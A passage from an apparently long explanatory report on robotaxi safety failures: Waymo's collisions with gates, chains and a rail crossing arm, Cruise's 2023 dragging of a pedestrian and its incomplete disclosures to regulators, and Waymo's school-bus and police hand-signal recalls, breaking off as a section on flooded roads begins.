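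Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. These are different failures, and better detection won't help if the planner treats a detected chain as unimportant. The 16 collisions may include both kinds, but Waymo did not say which were which. It left the filing's field for the cause of the defect blank, as it had in the pickup and pole filings.

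A chain might be hard to detect because it can be thinner than the gaps between a lidar's beams. Beams a tenth of a degree apart are about 3.5 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so a horizontal chain one centimetre thick could hang between two of them or return only a few scattered points. Even when the system detects it, a chain, like the cones around a fallen limb, takes up very little of the lane it closes.

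A gate is usually larger and easier to detect, but it moves. If it is open when a mapping car passes and shut when a robotaxi arrives, the map shows a clear route through it. NHTSA's investigators evidently considered this possibility, because in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) they asked how Waymo dealt with traffic control devices that had moved since it mapped an area, and how its cars recognised gated property. The questions suggest possible causes, but Waymo's recall report does not confirm them.

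The remedy was a software release dated 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo reported that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting such barriers, but gave no figures. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing implies that the car had not yet received the new software.

Waymo also said that before NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates. If so, its cars operated with a known weakness for at least six months. The report mentions no interim remedy, such as keeping cars away from gated roads. Waymo had corrected the pole defect within about two weeks, but that problem was narrower, since chains and gates vary much more in shape and position. Software that stopped for every thin object might also brake constantly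 for wires and branches.

### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) cites 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes and none involving an injury. In each incident, the Waymo car either was in a collision where no other vehicle was being driven or appeared to have broken traffic law. Waymo submitted the crash reports, as a standing federal order required. NHTSA found other incidents in public reports.

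Besides gates and chains, the investigation covered incidents in which Waymo cars hit parked vehicles, drove in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. The construction-zone problem led to a separate recall over closed freeway ramps, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In some of the incidents under investigation, a test driver was aboard and the driving system disengaged just beforehand.

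In June 2024, NHTSA said it was concerned that several collisions had involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" and that some had happened near pedestrians or other road users. The agency also counted gates and chains on private property as traffic control devices if they controlled traffic there. Under that definition, a car that drives into such a chain has also failed to obey a traffic control device. NHTSA asked Waymo for the cause of every incident, its monthly mileage over three years and any relevant software changes.

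Waymo, meanwhile, was discussing with NHTSA how to evaluate the "comparative risk" of driverless cars. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, because a fleet might crash less often than human drivers overall and still hit gates that almost any attentive person would avoid. The overall crash rate matters more for deciding whether the service makes roads safer, but NHTSA's comparison with a competent driver is better for finding specific defects that engineers could correct.

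NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months, and took no further action. It cited the pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

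*NHTSA closes Waymo investigation* (2025), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarised the result as a finding of "no systemic safety violations". That goes further than the grounds The Star reported, which were that Waymo had changed its software and filed recalls. Those grounds are weaker evidence about how safe the earlier software had been.

### The crossing gate in San Diego

On 17 November 2026 a Waymo car hit another barrier, though doing so may have been sensible. The car had stopped on the San Diego Trolley's light-rail tracks at a crossing near County Center/Little Italy station, with the gates down and the warning lights flashing. As a train approached, the car reversed through a gate arm, damaging it, and cleared the tracks. There were no reports of the train hitting the car. This account comes from The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley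 tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents that relies on press reports and doesn't link to any regulator's document.

Waymo had opened to the public in San Diego only eleven weeks earlier (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026). After the incident, local transport officials called for more local control over driverless cars (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

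With the car already on the rails and a train coming, breaking the arm was almost certainly safer than staying put. Crossing arms are light and break fairly easily, while a train needs a long distance to stop. The standard safety advice for a trapped human driver is to drive through the gate. An absolute rule against hitting barriers would have kept the car on the tracks, and so would a minimal-risk stop. A low damage score would have been correct for the arm, although the same kind of estimate was badly wrong for the Phoenix pole. Driving forward might have been even better if the far side was clear, since a car reversing through a gate could hit someone waiting behind it.

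However, a good outcome does not show that the system made a good decision. The planner may have weighed breaking the gate arm against a collision with a train. The car may instead have failed to detect the thin arm behind it, much as earlier cars had with chains, or a remote assistant may have suggested the manoeuvre. The three cases could look the same on video, and only Waymo's records could distinguish them.

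The clearer error was stopping on the tracks. Drivers learn not to enter a crossing until there is room on the other side. The press accounts do not establish why the car stopped. Earlier that year, on 7 January, another Waymo stopped on light rail tracks in Phoenix, and a passenger got out as trains approached from both directions, according to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks*. That Waymo then reversed along the tracks.

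An empty Waymo in Austin stopped between a railroad crossing's gate and the rails on 7 March, the date given in BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* describes the arm resting on the car's roof as a train sped past. Waymo said the car had made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and had been "acting conservatively" once the red lights began to flash. The car had approached at 22 miles an hour and started to slow about 13 metres before the gate. Stopping before the gate would have required braking at about 3.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but well within a car's ability on a dry road. The car braked more gently and stopped past the gate. Waymo then paused some of its rail crossings, according to MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After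 Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss*.

The Austin car was far enough from the rails to stay where it was, so driving through the gate would have had little benefit. The San Diego car could not safely stay where it was. If it had also braked because the lights began to flash, but a few metres further on, braking would have put it in the train's path.

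## Cruise in San Francisco in 2023: wet concrete, fallen wires and a person under the car

Waymo's early collisions with gates, poles and a towed pickup injured nobody. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise's driving system is no longer on the road, but the company published an engineering analysis that explains far more about the cause of this collision than Waymo's recall reports explain about the causes of Waymo's collisions.

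Cruise had offered driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. In December 2022 it asked the commission for permission to run a paid service throughout the city, at all hours and with no cap on the number of cars. The city objected, and its filings are a major public record of what the cars did in 2023. Officials wrote the filings to win limits on the expansion, so they chose the worst incidents, but they usually gave a date, a time and a street.

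### Tape, wires and fire scenes

On the evening of 21 March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through tape that closed a lane at Leavenworth and Clay streets. A storm had brought down overhead power lines belonging to Muni, the city's transit system, and one of the cars became entangled in them. In comments to the CPUC that May, San Francisco (2023) concluded that the cars could not detect the tape. They may instead have detected it and treated it as harmless. Tape does not damage a car, so a system that only estimates the harm of a collision would probably drive through it, even though the tape here warned of fallen cables that could entangle a car and may have been live.

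Two cars made the same mistake on the same evening, much as two Waymos hit the same pickup in Phoenix. The city argued in its filing that because Cruise's cars generally ran the same driving system, one car's error could count as 200 errors if the others would have done the same.

Early the next morning another Cruise car entered a work zone marked off with cones, also on Clay Street. On 19 May another drove through police tape into an active crime scene. A Cruise car also got stuck in wet concrete that year. Fresh concrete is about as flat as a finished road, so lidar gives little warning, and a car has to rely on the cones and signs around the concrete or on how the surface looks in camera images.

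The fire department had the most serious complaints. On 23 January a Cruise car drove into a fire scene, and a firefighter could stop it only by banging on the hood and smashing a window. By May the department's staff had reported 18 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with their work, most of them involving Cruise. By 7 August the total for all driverless cars, including Waymo's, had reached 55, according to the city's application for a rehearing that September (San Francisco, 2023).

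Some of the cars had blocked fire stations or routes to emergencies, and others had driven close to crews or run over hoses. A car that drives over an empty hose can catch it in a wheel and sweep nearby firefighters off their feet. If the hose is full, it can burst and cut off the water. One Cruise car badly damaged two hose fittings during a drill.

To get a car moved, firefighters had to phone the company or talk to its remote staff through the car's window, and most firefighters don't carry phones on emergency calls. Cruise told the commission that it had sent people to retrieve cars 177 times, and that this took 14 minutes on average. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, dismissed the problem as "a 15-minute traffic delay", but the fire chief pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

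The commission approved the expansion in August anyway. On 17 August a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire department vehicle answering an emergency call with its lights and sirens on, and the two collided. The DMV then persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. A 2024 state law, which the California State Assembly describes as a response to the city's public safety officials, requires companies to keep a dedicated emergency phone line. It also lets officials send a company an electronic message telling it to keep its cars out of an area.

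### The collision of 2 October

At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market streets, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the intersection. A woman had begun to cross at the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

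Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the robotaxi's video and sensor data to reconstruct what happened next. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi first touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the woman on the pavement, and the system correctly classifies her as a pedestrian | – |
| −7.9 | She steps into the far crossing | – |
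| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.3 | The system classifies her correctly for the last time | – |
| −0.25 | The system commands braking and a turn to the right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and the anti-lock brakes activate | – |
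| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, reaching 7.7 mph | – |
| +3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion | – |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop | – |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest | 0 |

The system tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately until the first impact, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it used those predictions only to check whether either would enter its own path, not whether the Nissan might hit her or where she might go if it did. So the robotaxi continued through the junction and sped up slightly. Cruise used a learned network for prediction, but Exponent attributes the omission to the system's route planning. The published version of Exponent's report redacts most of the planner's design.

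Once the woman was tumbling over the Nissan, the system identified her only intermittently. It registered an unknown object that it couldn't track accurately, and finally only that something occupied the space ahead. It braked so late that it slowed by only half a mile an hour before hitting her. Cruise later told NHTSA that the car had "braked aggressively". It did brake hard, but nearly all of the slowing came after the impact.

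Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the two impacts. This estimate is reasonable for a driver surprised by the first impact, but one who had already noticed someone standing in front of a moving car might have stopped in time. Exponent gives a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for expected hazards, so that driver would have needed 2.2 to 2.8 seconds in all.

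The case for the software is weaker, because a computer does not need a human driver's two seconds to start braking. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the collision, which left the system about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian to give one. Exponent nonetheless wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to that impact. It listed as a contributing factor the system's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane.

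### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi caused the dragging, regardless of who was at fault for the first impact. After a collision, a separate part of Cruise's software determined how the car should stop, based partly on what it had hit and which side of the car had made contact. The right response to a frontal collision like this one was for the car to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less severe side collision, the car would move out of traffic to the edge of the road.

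The software determined where the impact had occurred from the position of the object it had been tracking just beforehand. By then the relevant lidars could detect only one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent outward toward the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

That choice resulted from an error about her position. Recognising her as a person would not have changed the choice, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user. An unidentified object therefore got the same response as a pedestrian.

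A map error made the outcome worse. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right, which was an acceptable place to stop even for the manoeuvre it had wrongly chosen. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system searched for another place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the collision. An incomplete map edge also contributed to Waymo's crash into the Phoenix pole.

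The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, too short for remote staff to intervene. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote worker in Arizona saw the woman thrown onto the car and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. The investigators could not interview either worker to confirm this.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended because her body made the left rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction that required an immediate stop. Nothing in Exponent's account suggests that the system ever identified a person under the car.

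Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is dangerous if someone is under the car, and the software pulled over without establishing that no one was there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Stopped cars can also cause harm, for example when a whole fleet stops in traffic, but blocking the lane for a few minutes was clearly the smaller risk here. The DMV found that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it.

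Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the incident. The components worked as Cruise had built them. The collision software looks largely hand-written, since it ranked collisions by severity and had a prescribed response for each level. But it depended on object tracks from the perception system, and the published version of the report removes most of the description of how that system worked. The failure therefore can't be attributed simply to a learned network encountering something absent from its training data.

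### The recall and the space beneath a car

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2 November 2023) covered 950 copies of the driving system. It described a defect that made the car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Software with this defect had been in use for two years.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to see how often the problem might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles, so it could easily have operated for years without discovering the flaw on the road. Over the 200 million miles that Waymo has since driven, the same rate would mean two to twenty such collisions.

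The filing mentions no interim remedy during the three-week review. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits.

Cruise updated its collision detection software and said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the update on test cars that had safety drivers and promised to update the driverless fleet before resuming service, but service never resumed. The filing describes no new sensor for the space under the car and no change to how the system predicts collisions between other road users. The update was a reasonable repair for the dragging, since a car that stays still after hitting a person doesn't need to locate the person exactly, but it would not have prevented the first impact.

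The software also wouldn't help a car that sets off with something already underneath it, because it acts only after registering a collision. In October 2025 a cat died under a Waymo in San Francisco. An animal that small may be below the view of sensors that face outward at traffic when it is close to the car, and it may be too light to disturb the wheels as the woman's body did. The Cruise data suggest two partial safeguards, though neither is as direct as a sensor that covers the underside. A car could keep track of anything that was last seen moving toward it and has not reappeared, and it could treat unexplained resistance at a wheel as a possible person or animal from the start.

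### What Cruise told the regulators

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole collision and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting those reports. At 3:45 the next morning, a senior engineer told colleagues in an internal message that the car had driven on with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met officials later that day.

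The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise published alongside Exponent's analysis, found that Cruise staff had planned to show officials the full 45-second video and wait for questions. The staff did not bring up the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed DMV staff ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any later movement. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the longer video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which version Cruise had played, but in either case nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging.

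On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited both the cars' performance and the misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. As Stanford CIS pointed out, the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, which fits poorly with the firm's finding on intent.

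Cruise paid three penalties, which came to about $2.1 million:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the collision |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record submitted to NHTSA |

The CPUC's penalty was the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order* concerned the reports Cruise filed one day and ten days after the collision, neither of which mentioned the dragging. Cruise first included it in a report on 3 November, a month late. The order required Cruise to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. The criminal fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for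 the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Cruise received all three penalties for what it had failed to report. It had also lost its permits partly because it gave an incomplete account of the collision, and it never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that no version of Cruise's driving system was still on public roads. It had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision and three in an injury. In all five collisions the car had tried to avoid the person. General Motors had already stopped funding the passenger service, and confirmed in February that the service would not return. It kept the technology for Super Cruise,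 the driver assistance system in its private cars.

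## School buses and police hand signals: cars that stopped and then moved off too soon

Cruise's robotaxi had already stopped in San Francisco when its software made it move again, and it dragged a woman along the street. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began making a similar but far less harmful mistake. They slowed or stopped for school buses, as the law requires, but then drove on while children might still be crossing. A year later, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they might move off too soon after stopping for a police officer's hand signal.

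When children get on or off an American school bus, red lights flash and a small stop sign, called the stop arm, swings out from the bus's left side. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions generally has to stop and stay stopped until the driver turns off the lights and folds the arm back. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them.

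### A feature for keeping out of the way

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, describes a defect in 3,067 cars with the company's fifth-generation driving system. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had finished signalling. Waymo traced the fault in some detail in this report, whereas its earlier recall reports explained little about why the software had failed.

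Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the system could calculate that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, even though the bus's signals required it to wait.

The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo did not describe the faulty predictions, but the system may have predicted that a bus stopped for children was about to leave, since the two situations look much alike. A car standing near the bus's front bumper would then appear to be blocking it. For a city bus with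 its doors shut, the same conclusion might well be right.

The fault therefore came from combining an existing feature with a new prediction method. Engineers who tested either one alone might have found nothing wrong. Waymo's prediction software is largely learned, and a rule about priority vehicles could well be hand-written, but the filing doesn't establish either for this release.

The feature is useful because a car that never moved aside would cause the trouble that San Francisco's fire department complained of in 2023. Waymo kept it, but in the new software avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The release also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not specify.

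The first event that Waymo linked to the defect happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers studying a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with their stop arms extended found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out the correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, so the last car was repaired eight weeks after the first known event.

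Waymo knew of no collisions from the defect, but it knew of 12 citations, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November, when the rollout was nearly over. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed evidence that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to file a recall.

Waymo's engineers had noticed a rise in the rate, which implies that its cars sometimes passed school buses before the August release too. The filing explains the increase but not necessarily the earlier cases.

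### The record in Atlanta and Austin

The problem became public in September 2025, when WXIA-TV in Atlanta aired a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and at first stopped. It then steered briefly right to miss the corner of the bus, turned left across the front of the bus, and turned left again to drive along its whole left side. It passed the crossing control arm, close to children who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

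The Atlanta incident happened on 22 September, the date of the first event in Waymo's filing. They may be the same event, but the descriptions don't quite match. NHTSA wrote that the car stopped, while Waymo wrote that its car slowed to 5 miles an hour and that it had found the event through its own monitoring. NHTSA had only the Atlanta report when it opened the investigation, but it judged that similar incidents had probably already happened because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

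Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, mostly in Austin, where the school district wrote to the company that this had happened 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was "still in the road", according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children commonly travelled to and from school. On 24 November NHTSA's head of defects investigation asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

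Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but would not suspend service around schools because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo would have lost some hours of business on school days by suspending service as the district requested, but this interim remedy would have protected children even if the company had misunderstood the fault.

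The district already had reason to doubt the fixes, because five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* places five incidents in November and another on 1 December. The November incidents are weaker evidence against the fix than the December one, because some cars did not get the new software until 17 November. By 1 December, every affected car had been running it for at least two weeks.

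Waymo's safety chief, Peña, said in a statement about the recall that the company's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. That overall rate is weak evidence of how safe the cars are around school buses. Children step out from in front of a bus because they expect traffic to stay still, so a car that moves then puts them in danger.

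### The remote assistant who answered "No"

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA asked what part remote assistance played at stopped school buses and what criteria the driving system or a remote worker had for deciding that a car could pass one. It also requested video of any remote help given during an incident. Less than six weeks later, a remote worker in Michigan incorrectly answered a request for help from a Waymo in Austin.

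The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

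Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus. The remote assistant, who worked in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, only one of them a Waymo. Until the assistant answered its question, the Waymo had behaved better than the traffic around it. The question suggests that the system had detected a possible school bus with active signals but was not confident enough to decide alone. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered incorrectly. The camera view may have been poor, for example, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading.

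Waymo's position that remote staff only give advice is hard to apply to this case. The remote assistant did not steer or press a pedal, but the car was waiting for one piece of information and moved off once the assistant supplied it. The lane ahead was probably clear, so a collision check would not have caught the error. The case supports Koopman's view that a person can become the driver by supplying a single necessary input.

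The design also relied heavily on one word from the remote assistant. Waiting for a school bus usually takes only a minute or so, while passing one wrongly could kill a child. The car could therefore have stayed put, whatever the assistant said, until its own perception system also detected that the signals were off. Waymo might object that a car with a persistent perception error would then block the lane indefinitely, which remote staff are there partly to prevent. Asking a second assistant to check would be an easy compromise.

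The NTSB published preliminary facts on 3 March but has yet to determine the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings. The agency is also investigating a passing on 14 January, which involved a bus on a route for children with special needs, and one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

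### The second federal inquiry

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents. It closed its original investigation in favour of the new one, and it can press for another recall if it finds the first repair inadequate.

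The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's opening document, points out. The published counts cover different things:

| Count | What it covers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 citations | Passings linked to the recalled defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo |
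| 19 violations | Austin, from the start of the school year to November 2025 | Austin school district |
| 6 violations | Atlanta | Atlanta's public schools |
| 8 citations | Austin, as listed in the November 2026 recall query | NHTSA |

Drivers who pass a stopped school bus aren't always cited, which may explain some of the differences between districts. Austin's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so its record is probably more complete than those of districts without them. The most useful missing figure is the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered, which NHTSA asked for in December 2025. Without it, outsiders can't compare Waymo's rate of illegal passing with that of human drivers or calculate how much the rate changed after the repair.

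NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the repair does not prove that the repair failed. The defective software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while NHTSA's original investigation stayed open for almost a year after the repair, and Waymo's fleet grew. More incidents could therefore have accumulated after the repair even at a lower rate. At least one of them, on 12 January, involved a remote assistant's mistake that the new software was not designed to prevent. But the finding does show that Waymo was wrong to believe in December 2025 that its fixes had been enough.

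Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. If so, the problem may have shrunk a good deal, because March to November includes roughly five months of school. But citations are an imperfect measure. The first known Waymo incident didn't lead to one, and a school district without cameras on its buses would miss many others.

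### An officer who disappeared from view

Waymo filed the hand-signal recall on 19 November 2026, together with a recall over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. According to a summary of NHTSA's notice by the Chinese news outlet 界面, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a car that had stopped at an officer's signal might not remain stationary, and could cause a collision if it entered the junction without permission.

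Police direct traffic by hand when the lights have failed, after a crash, or when a concert or football match lets out. Drivers must follow the officer's signals even when they contradict a traffic light. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo's recall came after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. The article doesn't give the date or place of the collision.

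A crash in Austin in May 2026 resembles this account. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a Waymo that approached a junction where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and went ahead. An officer had directed a car into the junction from another street, and the Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars collided. The report gives a speed of 8 miles an hour and no injuries. It doesn't mention an obstructed officer, so it's unclear whether this collision led to the recall.

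In the Austin case, the Waymo appears to have treated the junction like one with a stop sign. It stopped and checked for a gap in traffic before entering. That routine is correct where drivers take turns, but when an officer is directing traffic, a gap doesn't give the waiting driver permission to go. The officer may have left it to let another line of cars through, for example.

界面 describes the recalled software as any version earlier than a release of 17 September 2026, while Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the hand-signal update on 6 November. Both can be true if Waymo began installing the corrected release in September and finished seven weeks later. The school-bus correction reached the whole fleet in only 12 days, so Waymo presumably considered the hand-signal defect less urgent or included its correction in a normal release. Waymo finished each correction before it filed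 the corresponding recall.

The hand-signal recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The two generations carry different sensors, so a weakness in one particular camera or lidar is an unlikely cause. More likely, both ran software that handled the officer's signal in the same way. Waymo has not disclosed whether that software was learned from data or written by hand.

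### Did the two defects have a common cause?

The two recalls look like the same problem, in which a car recognised a signal to stop, obeyed it, and then no longer treated it as binding. Waymo's description of the school-bus defect supports this for the first recall. The fault could occur only when a car had stopped or was stopping for the bus, and the remedy changed which of two considerations took priority. The perception system could have detected the flashing lights correctly the whole time, but the planner gave them less weight than the supposed obstruction.

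The same description fits what the car did in the hand-signal recall, but probably not why. A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck keeps waiting, because the officer is still in charge of the junction. The Waymo seems not to have retained the instruction once it could no longer see the officer, and no competing goal need have been involved. If so, the system needed some way to remember the officer's order, whereas the school-bus defect called for a change in priorities, and fixing either one would not have helped with the other.

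The way these systems plan makes both kinds of failure more likely. A robotaxi keeps replanning, so it must decide again and again to stay stopped, whereas a human driver who has decided to wait for a bus doesn't reconsider several times a second. If a car plans ten times a second and waits 30 seconds at a bus, it has to make the right decision 300 times in a row. If each decision had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the car would leave early at about 3% of such stops. Real errors aren't independent, because the same misleading scene tends to produce the same wrong decision repeatedly, but a single error can be enough to start the car moving.

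Engineers could make the car stay stopped until it detects a clear signal to go, such as the stop arm folding or the officer waving it on. But the car would then be stuck in the junction if it missed the signal or none came, as when an officer walks away without waving anyone through or a bus's stop arm jams. It would have to ask a remote assistant, whose answer could also be wrong. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. Hogan groups the hand-signal problem with an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back freeway traffic.

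Some of the school-bus incidents don't fit the common description. On 12 January the Waymo was unsure whether the signals were active, and a person told it that they were not, so the failure was in recognizing the signals, before any decision about whether they were binding. The passings before the August 2025 release must also have had another cause. Public accounts establish that the car stopped first in at least one of the district's 19 violations, but they don't establish this for all of them. If a car never slowed for the bus, that would suggest a perception fault, which changing the planner's priorities would not fix.

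## Flooded roads in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road. As in the school-bus cases, the car responded to the hazard at first, by slowing down, but then carried on. It drove into the water, which swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

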